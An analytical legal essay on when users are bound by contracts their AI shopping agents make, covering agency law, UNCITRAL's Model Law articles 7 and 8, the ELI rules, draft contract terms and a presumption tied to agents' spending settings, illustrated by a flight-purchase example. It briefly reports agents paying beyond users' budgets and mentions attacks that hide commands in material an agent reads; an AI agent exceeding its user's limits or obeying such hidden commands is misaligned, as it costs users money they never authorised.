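# Default authority rules, spending limits and human confirmation thresholds for AI agents

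## How software can commit its user to a contract

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal for a person or firm, called the user, and can take steps with legal effect, such as placing an order or accepting a website's terms. The seller is the other party to the contract the agent makes, and the provider is the company that supplies the agent to the user. Software has no money or legal standing of its own, so an agent's order has legal effect only if the law treats it as some person's order. A rule that does this is called a rule of attribution.

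Holding users to contracts made by their AI agents causes trouble mainly when an agent spends too much or agrees to something the user cannot undo. Lawmakers, payment companies and scholars have proposed ways to settle such cases in advance: a presumption that the agent has no authority beyond its settings, caps on spending, compulsory human confirmation for large or irreversible commitments, and rules on who bears the loss when the agent exceeds its authority. Some of these already operate in payment systems. All draw on much older law about people who make contracts for others.

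### From instruction to payment

A purchase begins with an instruction, usually in ordinary language. *The Next AI Frontier*, a briefing by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the example of a user who asks for a weekend in Miami for under $700, at the hotel where she stayed last time, plus a carry-on bag she had been looking at. From that one request, the agent has to compare flights, choose one, fill in the checkout and pay. The agent also has settings that may restrict its purchases by seller, purpose, amount and date, and these recorded limits are its configured scope. The user's instruction can conflict with these settings.

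AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, shows the later steps. Its specification, the *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles, though one company may fill several. A shopping agent finds the product and assembles the order. The merchant sends back a signed record of the items and the price. Once someone has approved that record, a credential provider (the firm that holds the user's means of payment) releases a credential for this purchase, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. The fifth role is a "trusted surface", a screen where the user gives consent, which must run on fixed code with no language model.

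The order and the payment are separate steps, often handled by different firms that do not all see the same facts. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from a banking conference that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

How much of this the agent does alone varies. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, set out four degrees of delegation:

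- The agent fills the cart or drafts the order, and nothing happens until the user says yes.
- The agent carries out routine, low-stakes tasks by itself, such as renewing a subscription, within a maximum amount or a list of approved services.
- The agent books, buys and sometimes signs for the user, under a permission that outsiders can verify.
- The agent runs a whole chain of actions across several services: it compares, books, pays and forwards the invoice.

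Some products on sale in late 2026 require the user to approve each purchase, while others can buy automatically once the user has set a condition. ChatGPT Wallet, which lets OpenAI's agents pay sellers, requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a fingerprint or face scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). Amazon's shopping assistant can either put items in a cart for the customer to review or buy an item automatically at a target price, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). In Amazon's example, the customer tells the assistant to buy a pair of headphones at $75 or less, and it completes the purchase with the customer's default payment method when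 the price drops. When Modern Retail tested an earlier version for *Amazon's shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, the customer ticked a box once to confirm the price condition and had 24 hours after the purchase to cancel, before the goods shipped.

AP2 covers the same two extremes, which it calls "human present" and "human not present". In the first mode, the user sees and approves the exact order. In the second, she approves constraints beforehand, the agent signs the final order with its own digital key, and the merchant and payment firms check the order against the constraints.

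Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that users will not keep approving every purchase, and should not, since an agent that needs such approval is only "a faster checkout button". OpenAI also expects users to delegate more over time. The legal difference between approving each purchase and delegating it is large. A user who approves the exact order has accepted the contract herself, and the software has only filled in the form. If she approved only an instruction, perhaps weeks earlier, she never saw the contract that supposedly binds her.

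### Actual and apparent authority

People have had others make contracts for them for centuries, under what is now called agency law. Agency law uses the word "agent" more narrowly than the software industry does. The American Law Institute, a private body, publishes a summary of American case law on agency that courts often rely on. Its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) define agency as a relationship between two persons, in which the principal shows assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Such an agent can bind the principal to a third party in two main ways.

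Actual authority is power that the principal has in fact given. An agent has it when the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants the act done. The principal may grant it expressly or by implication, through the job the agent is given. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, describe a whiskey bar manager who is in charge of the menu. In January she orders supplies for alcohol-free cocktails on the bar's behalf. Nobody told her to, but buying what the menu needs is part of her job, so the order binds the bar.

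Apparent authority (English and Australian lawyers often say "ostensible") binds a principal who did not authorise the agent's act but led the other side to believe the agent had the power to do it. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a 1917 case, *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, in which a record company engaged singers for recitals. The company had authorised its hiring agent to promise fees only on condition that each recital brought in revenue. The agent promised the fees unconditionally, as was normal in the music business, and the singers knew nothing of the restriction. The court held the company liable despite the undisclosed limit, because the company had put the agent in a position from which any singer would infer the usual power to hire on the usual terms.

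The doctrine applies only if the third party's belief is reasonable and traces back to something the principal did. DeMott compares *Kidd* with a 2006 case in which a man used an e-mail address at a company where he held no position to order scrap railcars, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued the company and lost, because an e-mail address alone is almost no evidence of what its holder is authorized to buy.

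Disputes also arise over these two forms of authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that principals who want to escape a contract typically argue that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. When the agent is software, a principal can make both arguments from the start.

### Why software fits the doctrine badly

The law requires little of an agent. DeMott points out that even a minor can serve as one and can bind an adult principal to a contract that the minor could not make alone. But an agent must be a legal person, meaning a human being, a company, or some other body that can hold rights and owe obligations. A computer program can do neither, so it cannot legally be an agent.

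A human agent who goes beyond the principal's instructions breaches a duty, and the principal can sue for the loss. In *Kidd*, the record company could at least sue its hiring agent. A user whose software overspends has no such recourse, since software cannot be a defendant and has no assets to pay with. Agency also requires the agent to agree to act for the principal and under the principal's control, and it brings duties of loyalty and obedience. Software does not agree to anything, and any promise to the user comes from its provider, in the terms of service. The test for actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, so it is odd to apply it to a language model.

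According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer scientists have well-developed ideas about making a system do what its principal wants and no more, but have thought much less about loyalty and about the third parties an agent deals with, such as the seller.

### Tool or agent

Lawyers have responded in two broad ways. The tool view treats the agent as an instrument of whoever uses it. DeMott, who was the Restatement's sole Reporter (principal drafter), compares a program that makes contracts to a typewriter or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions, even in ways that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other faulty equipment. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews a 2026 article in which DeMott extends this position to agentic AI, calling it an "instrumentality" that a developer creates and a user deploys, and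 the legal agent of neither.

Courts have mostly leaned the same way, though on facts that differ from a purchase by a shopping agent. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, discuss two cases. Quoine, which ran a bitcoin trading platform, cancelled trades that algorithms had made at around 250 times the market rate during a technical fault. It argued that the programs were like human agents, who would have noticed the mistake. The Singapore courts disagreed, holding that the programs were deterministic "mere machines" and that the programmer's knowledge was what mattered. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. The first decision relied on the programs being deterministic,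 which language models are not, and the second concerned a seller's bot that gave bad information. A September 2026 ruling by a US federal appeals court is closer to the user's situation. It held that when an agent enters a password-protected website, the person who directed it there is responsible and the developer is not, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026). However, that ruling concerns access and doesn't settle any question about contracts.

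The agent view borrows from agency law because software that chooses among options resembles an employee more than a fax machine. Few of its defenders want to make software a legal person. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz, whom Gilbert + Tobin quote, would treat algorithms as "constructive agents", meaning agents only for the purpose of working out what their principals owe. Others use agency law mainly to identify problems. Kolt (2026) finds problems of unequal information, discretion and loyalty, then warns that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring, enforcement) may fail with systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also takes the list of problems from agency law but looks to software engineering for solutions. Stern and Greenwood look instead to a real legal person, the provider. Because it runs the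 software for the customer, it might be the customer's legal agent, with an agent's duties.

Part of agency law may apply even if software is treated as a tool. According to Mik, DeMott accepts that apparent authority could be a basis for liability when someone holds out a "non-person tool" to others. Mik doubts this because apparent authority requires the third party to see two entities, a principal and a representative, and a customer dealing with a shop's bot sees only the shop. She adds that if the software is a tool, its user is liable anyway, so the doctrine is unnecessary. Her first point seems right for a shop's own bot but is weaker for a buyer's agent that presents a credential at a seller's checkout showing whom it buys for.

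Whether the law treats software as a tool or as an agent matters most when the software overspends. On a strict tool view, the software has no authority to exceed, so the user is bound by whatever it produces unless a statute, a contract or a general doctrine such as mistake provides an exception. Attribution statutes mostly start from this rule and then address exceptions. The agent view limits what can bind the user. Rida, describing European civil law, writes that the user is bound only within the authority she gave, subject to apparent authority, even though the software is not a legal person. A rule that ties an agent's power to its settings takes this limit from agency law but still treats the software as a tool.

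### Default and mandatory rules

Any such rule must also be either a default, which applies unless the parties agree otherwise, or mandatory, which applies whatever they agree. A single section of the American Law Institute's text contains both. A principal can revoke an agent's actual authority "notwithstanding any agreement" between them, so a promise never to revoke does not preserve the authority. But if a shareholder has validly given someone an irrevocable proxy to vote her shares, an attempt to revoke it fails "unless otherwise agreed". The difference matters for AI agents because the provider usually drafts the terms and the user usually accepts them unread, so a clause she never saw can remove a protective default.

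### A flight for under $400

Suppose a user tells her agent to book a return flight for under $400. The agent's settings allow up to $500 per purchase and require no confirmation.

In variant A, the agent buys a non-refundable fare at $460. That is above her instruction and within her settings.

In variant B, the agent buys a non-refundable fare at $1,900, above both amounts. The $500 limit exists only in the agent's app. When the app fails to apply it, the payment goes through because neither the airline nor the card system is checking for that limit. Under AP2's second mode, the merchant and the payment firms would have to check the order against any price limit in the constraints the user had approved.

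Gilbert + Tobin cite an experiment in which AI agents shopping for mobile phones paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget 10% of the time. The share rose toward 20% when the budget was mid-range. Wagman gives the example of an agent that has a $5,000 budget for a family holiday and books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. Every payment is authorised and every seller delivers, and she finds no rule that decides who should bear the loss.

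A rule for the flight purchase has to settle whether the user is bound to the airline, whether the spending limit was the $400 she asked for, the $500 in the settings or the most her card would allow, and whether a human should have approved the purchase first because of its price or because it was nonrefundable. It also has to settle who ultimately pays, since a user may owe the airline the full fare and still have a claim against the provider.

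## The starting rule that the user is bound, and its exception for unexpected actions

The usual starting rule is that a person who uses software to make contracts is bound by what the software does. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body that drafts commercial laws for states to adopt, sets out a detailed version in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. It adopted the text in July 2024 and later published it with a guide to each article. The Model Law applies to any computer system that can act without a person reviewing or intervening. That includes systems that may respond differently to the same input, so it covers AI agents built on language models. It also covers consumer purchases, but consumer protection law prevails where the two conflict.

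A model law has legal force only where a state enacts it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly recommended that all states consider enacting this one, and more than 90 states have enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, which is an encouraging precedent. But in May 2026 Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, still expected legislation to take time because lawmakers have other priorities. They are drafting contract terms that would let firms adopt the substance of the Model Law in the meantime. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, reports that an expert group set up by the European Commission is preparing model terms that will also draw on the Model Law. Its articles may therefore apply to many businesses by contract before they apply by statute.

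### Whose order it is

Article 7 deals with attribution, which means deciding whose action something is. Under paragraph 1, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for this, that procedure takes priority between them. It may be in a framework contract between two firms or in the rules of a platform that both have joined. For instance, a travel marketplace's rules could treat every order from a customer's account as that customer's order, whether she or her agent placed it. Such a rule can cover steps before a contract is formed, such as making an offer, as well as what happens afterwards.

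Most shoppers have no such agreement with the seller, and for them paragraph 2 applies. It attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Those words need interpreting, because the user, the provider and perhaps a marketplace could all be described as using a shopping agent. According to the guide, the aim is to find the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. It lists five factors that may help:

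- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action
- who benefits from the action
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade usage and any established practice between the parties.

In the flight example, most of these point to the user. She put the agent to work, set the budget and will take the flight. Control is less clear, since the provider wrote the software and probably runs it on its own servers. The guide deals with this by separating use from operation. A company that offers a system as a service may be its operator, but paragraph 2 does not depend on who the operator is. The earlier *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, 2022) instead attributed automated decisions to the operator, a word that could describe the provider of a hosted shopping agent about as well as it describes the customer.

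Whether the agent's actions are attributed to the user does not depend on her actual state of mind, so she does not have to know what the agent is doing at each step. If she was using the agent for her employer, ordinary agency law still determines whether the employer is bound through her.

Under paragraph 3, nobody can deny attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". So the user cannot deny that the $1,900 ticket was her purchase just because she never imagined the agent would buy it. She has to rely on another rule, such as the law of mistake.

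Paragraph 4 then leaves the consequences of attribution to other law. Attribution, in the guide's sense, only connects a system's output to a person instead of to the system itself. Article 7 makes the agent's order the user's order, but does not by itself bind her to anything. Contract law determines whether the order created a valid contract and what she owes under it. Even if the contract is hers, she may be able to cancel it for mistake. Any claim she has against the provider for supplying a faulty agent is also separate, and a later section covers it.

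### The American statute

The United States has legislated on this for much longer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model statute that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents did or looked at the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one.

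*Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording how agents consent to the terms of the services they use, describes section 14 as binding the human principal even without awareness. That is usually the result, but the section itself only removes the objection that no human was involved when the contract was made. A separate section of the act covers attribution, meaning whether an electronic record was the act of the person concerned. The official commentary treats the agent as that person's tool for this purpose, and general contract law governs the remaining questions.

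The act has no closely comparable exception for unexpected actions by a person's own software. It lets an individual undo her own error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. This helps a person who types 11 instead of 1 on an airline's website, but not a person whose own agent orders 11 tickets without any mistake on her part.

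### The exception in article 8

UNCITRAL's drafters wrote an exception for that situation. The guide starts from the principle that a party who uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output, and article 8 softens this. It prevents the other side from relying on the action if two things are true in light of all the circumstances:

- The user "could not reasonably have expected the action".
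- The seller "knew or could reasonably be expected to have known" that she did not expect it.

If both are true, the user can deny that there is a contract, or accept the contract but deny that a particular surprising term is part of it. The action is still attributed to her, but the seller loses the right to enforce the contract or the term she denies.

The requirement about the user's expectations is objective. A court would look at what someone in her position could reasonably have expected when the agent acted, given the kind of contract, the type of transaction and trade practice. The court may also consider what she was told about how the agent works, though the guide adds that she may not have understood it well enough for that to be decisive. During the negotiations, delegates described unexpected actions as those where the party would not have made the contract, or would have made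 it only on fundamentally different terms.

The seller counts as knowing if they actually knew that the user did not expect the action, or if a reasonable person in the seller's situation would have known.

Article 8 applies largely regardless of what caused the unexpected action. It extends to programming errors, transmission errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed but still produce something nobody foresaw.

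The whole article is optional, which UNCITRAL indicated by printing it in square brackets. Some participants thought existing doctrines such as mistake could already handle these cases, and that a special rule might interfere with those doctrines. The article also fits poorly with UNCITRAL's usual policy of applying the same law whatever medium the parties use, because it gives people who contract through software an excuse that people who contract in person lack. Other participants argued that some countries would find it useful. Even where a state enacts it, the parties can agree to exclude it.

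It contains no rule on the burden of proof either. National law would therefore determine whether the user has to prove what the seller should have known. A consumer with no access to the seller's systems could find that hard to prove. The guide acknowledges a related difficulty on the user's own side, since it may be impossible to explain why an AI system produced a given output.

### The flight under article 8

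In variant A, where the agent paid $460 despite the $400 instruction, the user would probably fail on both requirements. An extra $60 hardly makes the contract fundamentally different, and by leaving the limit at $500 she had allowed for purchases of that size. To the airline, the order looked like an ordinary ticket purchase, with no mention of the $400 instruction.

In variant B, the user has a good case that she could not have expected the purchase. The $1,900 fare was nearly five times what she asked for, and a reasonable user expects a spending limit to work. The airline could reply that everyone knows AI agents make mistakes, and could point to findings like those in the phone-shopping experiment. But if knowing that agents make mistakes made every error foreseeable, article 8 would stop applying to the systems it was written for. The better question seems to be whether she could have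 expected an error of this kind and size, and she probably could not have expected a purchase at almost four times a fixed limit.

She would still lose, however, because the airline had no way of learning about a limit that existed only in her app. It sold a seat at its published price, and plenty of people pay $1,900 for a flight. Article 8 would let her escape if the order had arrived with the $500 limit attached and the airline had ignored it, or if the airline had planted text on its website that caused the agent to overspend. It might also help if the price were obviously absurd, say $190,000 for an economy seat. It does little for a user whose agent pays a normal market price for something she did not want, which is probably the more common way for a shopping agent to go wrong.

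### Whose knowledge counts when no one is watching

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, concerned cancelled trades made at absurd prices. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce can the law of contract adapt* recounts that a technical fault had cut Quoine's platform off from outside price data. A program belonging to a trading firm, B2C2, then offered to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, at about 10 bitcoin each, when the market rate was about 0.04. The platform's own software was closing out other customers' leveraged positions and bought the ether for them at the best price available. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

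Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake. In Singapore, as in England, that defence depends on what the other side knew about the mistake, and no human at B2C2 had been watching. The majority therefore considered the knowledge of the programmer, who had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for times when the platform supplied too little market data. It asked whether, at any time between writing the program and the trades, he knew or should have known that a buyer would accept such a price only by mistake, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The court found that he lacked the necessary knowledge and held Quoine liable for reversing the trades.

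The majority also considered that the buyers had been mistaken about how the platform would operate, not about a term of the contract. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that such a trader would have thought something had gone badly wrong.

Article 8 would make part of this dispute easier. It requires only an action that the party could not reasonably have expected, not a mistake about a term, and a purchase at 250 times the going rate surely qualifies. B2C2's knowledge would still be difficult to judge. A reasonable person "in the same situation" as B2C2 might be a programmer choosing a fallback price for a market failure that may never happen, who would have had little reason to suspect a mistake, or a trader looking at the day's results, who would have seen it immediately.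 The article could therefore produce the majority's outcome or the dissent's, depending on whether the court imagines this person setting the price or reviewing the results.

UNCITRAL considered giving courts more guidance. One suggestion was that courts could determine a party's state of mind about its system's actions from how the system was designed and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation, which is close to the Singapore majority's approach. Because national laws and factual situations vary so much, the drafters left this out, so judges will have to identify the relevant factors themselves.

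The same problem will come up in ordinary shopping. An airline's booking system sells seats without anyone reviewing individual orders. If only the knowledge of the people who built the system counts, the airline will almost never know that a particular buyer's agent has malfunctioned. Courts that want the requirement to have an effect may need to consider what information reached the seller's system with the order and what a sensibly designed system would have done with it.

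### A test that looks only at the agent's behaviour

The European Law Institute, a non-profit body that drafts proposals for European legislation, adopted its own Model Rules for consumer contracts in April 2025. The rules use the term "digital assistant" for a consumer's AI agent. According to the Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 22 guards against malfunction and overreach by limiting how far the assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer when its behaviour deviates from reasonable expectations.

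Like UNCITRAL's article 8, the institute's rule uses a standard of reasonable expectation, but it applies the standard earlier, to decide whether the action is attributed to the user at all. If it isn't, the seller may never have had a contract with her. Under UNCITRAL's rules, the action remains attributed to the user, but the seller sometimes can't rely on it. Article 7 expressly rules out denying attribution solely because the action was unexpected.

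The practical difference depends on how much protection an innocent seller gets. In its account of article 22, the institute mentions only how the assistant behaved. Applied in those terms, the rule would release the user in variant B, because a spending limit that fails is a malfunction. The airline would then lose a sale that looked normal from its side. The user would have a harder case in variant A, because a fare within the agent's settings does not obviously defeat anyone's reasonable expectations.

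At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, asked whether the Model Rules are fair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. She also doubted that treating an assistant as a tool really differs from agency law, since the rules contain so many agent-like features. Article 22 illustrates her point, because a buyer could not normally escape a purchase by showing that an ordinary tool, such as a fax machine, had behaved unreasonably. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official who works on contract law for digital markets, praised the project but warned that some of its provisions might go too far and hold back innovation.

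Busch, who helped draft the institute's rules, finds that EU consumer law gives little specific guidance on how to divide the risk between consumer, provider and trader when an agent buys the wrong product or exceeds a spending limit.

The draft contract terms by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, which the institute has not yet approved, show that a rule can protect the other party without asking what it knew. They are meant for businesses that deal with each other under a framework agreement or on a shared platform. The parties first choose what counts as an "unexpected outcome". It can be an action outside the purposes stated in the contract, an action that was not reasonable to expect, or an action that departs from the parameters or objectives set by the user. (The next section takes up tests based on settings.) They then choose what follows:

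- The user is not bound by an unexpected outcome.
- The user may object promptly, and the parties review the action together and may decide that it does not bind her.
- The user is not bound and must give prompt notice that she rejects the action, but she may also choose to accept it.
- The user is not bound if she gives prompt notice, and she stays bound if she fails to.

None of these depends on what the other side knew, but three involve prompt notice. If a company's travel agent software bought the $1,900 ticket under such an agreement, the airline could probably resell the seat if it heard within the hour, but not if it heard a month later, after the flight. Joint review gives the company the least protection, because the airline has to agree before the company is released. The option to accept an unexpected outcome could also tempt a buyer to wait and see whether prices rose before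 keeping or rejecting an agent's strange purchase, which is presumably why the draft requires prompt notice.

### The case for binding the user

A seller who ships goods or holds a seat needs to know whether the order is binding. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says that, in agency law generally, clear rules on authority reduce uncertainty and so help markets work. If any purchase by an agent could later be undone, sellers might refuse agents altogether or charge them more. This is why it must be predictable who bears the risk. The argument that it should be the user rests on three further premises: she chose the tool, she gains from it, and the seller cannot inspect it.

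The user chose the agent and the seller had no part in that decision, which is a reason to put the risk on her rather than on the seller. But choosing an agent gives her little control over it. UNCITRAL notes that contracting parties now use systems run by third parties and have limited control over how those systems are programmed and operated. A user can pick a reputable product and set a limit, as the user in variant B did, but after that she has no practical way to prevent an error in the code. The provider is better able to prevent one, and participants at the institute's webinar discussed suppliers as best placed to avoid the risk. Her choice of agent therefore supports binding her to the airline much better than it supports making her bear the final loss.

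It is weaker still when someone has deliberately interfered with the agent. Busch describes attacks in which a dishonest trader or hacker tricks the agent into a transaction by hiding commands in material it reads or by altering an image in ways no human would notice. If the seller did this, article 8 works well, because the seller obviously knows the user did not expect the purchase. If a stranger did it and the seller is innocent, article 8 leaves the user bound, even though her choice of agent had little to do with the loss.

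A more basic objection is that choosing a tool is not agreeing to a contract. Scholz, in another passage that Gilbert + Tobin quote, argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intention to support a contractual promise. An instruction like "Find me something nice for my sister" falls well short of assent to a particular seller's terms. The traditional answer is that contract law mostly judges intention by what the other party could see, and the seller sees a complete and specific order. That answer works only if the seller has no access to the instruction.

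The user does gain from using the agent, but so do the provider, which collects fees or data, and the airline, which gets a sale it might not otherwise have made. Busch warns that a provider that sells its own products, or promotes those of paying partners, has an incentive to steer the agent towards those products. A user whose agent overspends for that reason has hardly benefited from the error. The user's gain seems a better reason to hold her to ordinary mistakes than to extreme ones. Someone who lets an agent book dozens of trips saves hours of searching and can fairly be asked to absorb an occasional ticket that costs $60 too much. One $1,900 ticket could wipe out years of that benefit, and she can't easily spread the loss over other purchases the way a provider with many customers could.

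The premise about what the seller can see is mostly true today, but it depends on technology more than the other premises do. *Law at the Speed of AI* observes that an organisation that accepts an unregistered agent doesn't know who the customer is, whether she authorised the agent, or how far any authority extends. It treats this as a reason for organisations to admit only registered agents that carry a record of the customer's consent. On this view, a seller's ignorance is partly a result of which agents it chooses to accept.

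*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes that agents carry credentials that would let the other side verify each grant of authority and its limits, so that sellers would have less need to rely on whether an agent appears to be authorised. It compares these credentials to the security procedures that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already recognises. Under that act, if two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can in some cases avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. A seller that agreed to check agents' credentials and then failed to do so might therefore lose the sale under existing American law. Google's AP2 protocol already provides for merchants to make such checks.

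Once the seller can read the limit, it is much harder for it to claim that it had no reason to know the purchase was unexpected. Article 8 would then protect users in cases like variant B without any change to its wording. But airlines would also have a reason to refuse credentials, because knowing the limit could lose them a sale, and refusing would let them say they didn't know it. Whether that works depends on what a court thinks a seller "could reasonably be expected" to know. If most airlines routinely checked agents' limits, one that had switched the check off would have trouble persuading a judge that its ignorance was reasonable.

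## Presuming that an agent's authority ends at its settings

Article 8 depends on what each side could reasonably have expected, which a court can only work out after the purchase. A lawmaker could instead base the rule on the agent's recorded settings, which exist before the purchase. Courts would then presume, unless someone proved otherwise, that an agent can bind its user to contracts within those settings but not beyond them.

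This presumption combines two rules, and a legislature could adopt either without the other. The inside rule protects the seller by binding the user to purchases within the settings. The outside rule protects the user from being bound by purchases beyond them.

### Who has to prove what

In American courts, a party who claims that an agent had authority generally has to prove it. Under the inside rule, though, the airline in variant A would only have to show that the order came from the user's agent and that $460 was within the $500 setting. The user would then have to prove that the agent lacked authority anyway.

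Her obvious evidence is the message in which she asked for a flight under $400. Whoever drafts the presumption has to decide whether that is enough. If a private message can defeat the inside rule, the rule gives little protection to sellers, who never see what users type to their agents. The rule works better if the user must also prove that the airline knew or should have known about the lower figure. Under that version, she has to pay for the $460 ticket.

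The outside rule leaves the burden of proof on the seller. In variant B, once the user shows that the limit was $500 when the agent bought the $1,900 ticket, the airline has to prove that she gave wider authority in some other way. For example, she may have told the agent to get her on the flight at any price, or often paid for purchases above the limit without complaint. If she learned of the price and took the flight anyway, she has probably adopted the contract, which lawyers call ratification. She owes the airline nothing if it can't prove either wider authority or ratification.

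Both rules assume that a court can find out what the settings were. The provider usually stores them and the user can look them up, but the airline has no access to them. A workable presumption would therefore require the user's side to produce the settings that applied at the time of the order. If the user's side didn't produce them, the court could treat the purchase as within the settings.

Limits that software enforces properly will seldom lead to a dispute. Riedl suggests that coded spending limits may restrain an AI agent more firmly than instructions restrain a human agent. The outside rule matters mainly when that software fails, as in variant B, or when the settings include a limit that no software checks, such as "business travel only". The inside rule would apply far more often. *AI Agents and the Law* mentions a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes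 and fees. That price is very high for eggs but well within a $500 limit, so the inside rule would make the user pay unless her settings also restricted what the bot could buy or the price per item.

### Proposals that come close

Several proposals contain part of the presumption. Among the scholarly ones, *How to Count AIs* (2026) comes closest. It proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", through which AI agents would hold property and make contracts. A public registry would record which assets each agent may trade for its A-corp, in which markets, until what date, and up to what amount, such as $10,000. A seller's system would check each order against the registry within milliseconds. An order outside the recorded limits would fail to verify, much as a card payment fails above the cardholder's limit.

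The registry is meant to stop an excessive order before a contract forms, whereas the presumption determines who is bound once an order has gone through. The A-corp would also be the party to the contract, and its human owner would normally lose no more than she had put into it. Within the recorded limits, the proposal is stricter than the inside rule, because any act under a valid key would count as the A-corp's own, and the A-corp could not argue that one of its AI agents had exceeded its instructions.

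The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would tie authority to a public filing. It would allow an AI agent to manage a company with a single owner. The company would have power to do whatever is necessary or convenient for the business described in its filed "statement of purpose". The bill would treat everyone who deals with the company as knowing what is in that filing, whether or not they have looked, but as knowing the company's private operating agreement only if they have received a copy.

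This resembles the outside rule, although the section on powers does not itself void a contract outside the stated purpose. English company law once made such contracts void. It treated traders as knowing a company's registered purposes, so they could lose a contract because of a document they had never read. Parliament has since largely abolished the rule, which is a reason to be wary of reviving it for software.

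The main federal bill on consumer agents is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026. It would let people appoint agents to act for them on large online platforms and would require those agents to follow their users' instructions, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that it does not address when an agent can legally bind its user. The earlier *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would let the Federal Trade Commission set the "authorized scope of delegated access" for agents in particular commercial settings. That power concerns what agents may do on a platform, but if the commission used it to set spending limits, courts might well treat those limits as evidence of an agent's authority.

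Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* proposes a presumption, but for the law on computer access. An agent carrying out its user's task would inherit the user's right to enter a website, within the limits of that task. The site's owner would have to prove that the agent was really serving its provider's interests. The proposal shows how a presumption can settle a dispute about delegation, but the right to enter a website is very different from the power to buy things on the user's behalf.

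### The draft terms for businesses

The closest drafted text is the model contract terms by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner for the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, the draft of 28 May 2026 is the seventh version, and the project now runs to March 2027.

Suppose the user in the flight example is a small company whose framework contract with the airline lets its agent buy tickets for up to $500. The draft requires the company to match its agent's settings to the contract's limits, and the company warrants that it has done so. If it sets the agent to $2,000 instead, it is in breach. This duty only makes sense where the contract states limits and the software lets the company set them.

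As a general rule, each party bears the legal effects of its own system's actions. The exceptions concern an "unexpected outcome", which has three alternative definitions. The contract test compares the action with the parameters or purposes stated in the contract, the expectation test with what the parties could reasonably have expected, and the settings test with the "parameters or objectives" that the user set in accordance with the contract.

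The settings test and the general rule together give nearly the whole presumption, but they lack a rule on proof. The company would probably have to prove that an outcome was unexpected, since courts often place the burden of proof on whoever relies on an exception.

The word "objectives" could also cause trouble, because an instruction to spend less than $400 looks like an objective that the company set. If it counts as one, the $460 ticket is an unexpected outcome even though it was within every setting. Firms that want sellers to be able to rely on the settings should delete the word or define it narrowly.

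The choice of test also matters if the company wrongly sets its agent to $2,000 and the agent buys the $1,900 ticket. Under the contract test, the purchase is unexpected because it exceeds the agreed $500. The company could avoid paying for the ticket despite having caused the problem, and the airline would have to claim damages for the incorrect setting. Under the settings test, the company would probably have to pay because the purchase matches the setting it chose. The drafters warn that the duty to match settings and the definition must be consistent.

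The table shows how these definitions, and the four possible terms on the consequences of an unexpected outcome, apply to both variants. In each variant, the agent is correctly set to $500.

| Term chosen | Variant A: $460 | Variant B: $1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract test (definition A) | Expected | Unexpected |
| Expectation test (definition B) | Probably expected | Probably unexpected |
| Settings test (definition C) | Expected, unless the $400 instruction is an "objective" | Unexpected |
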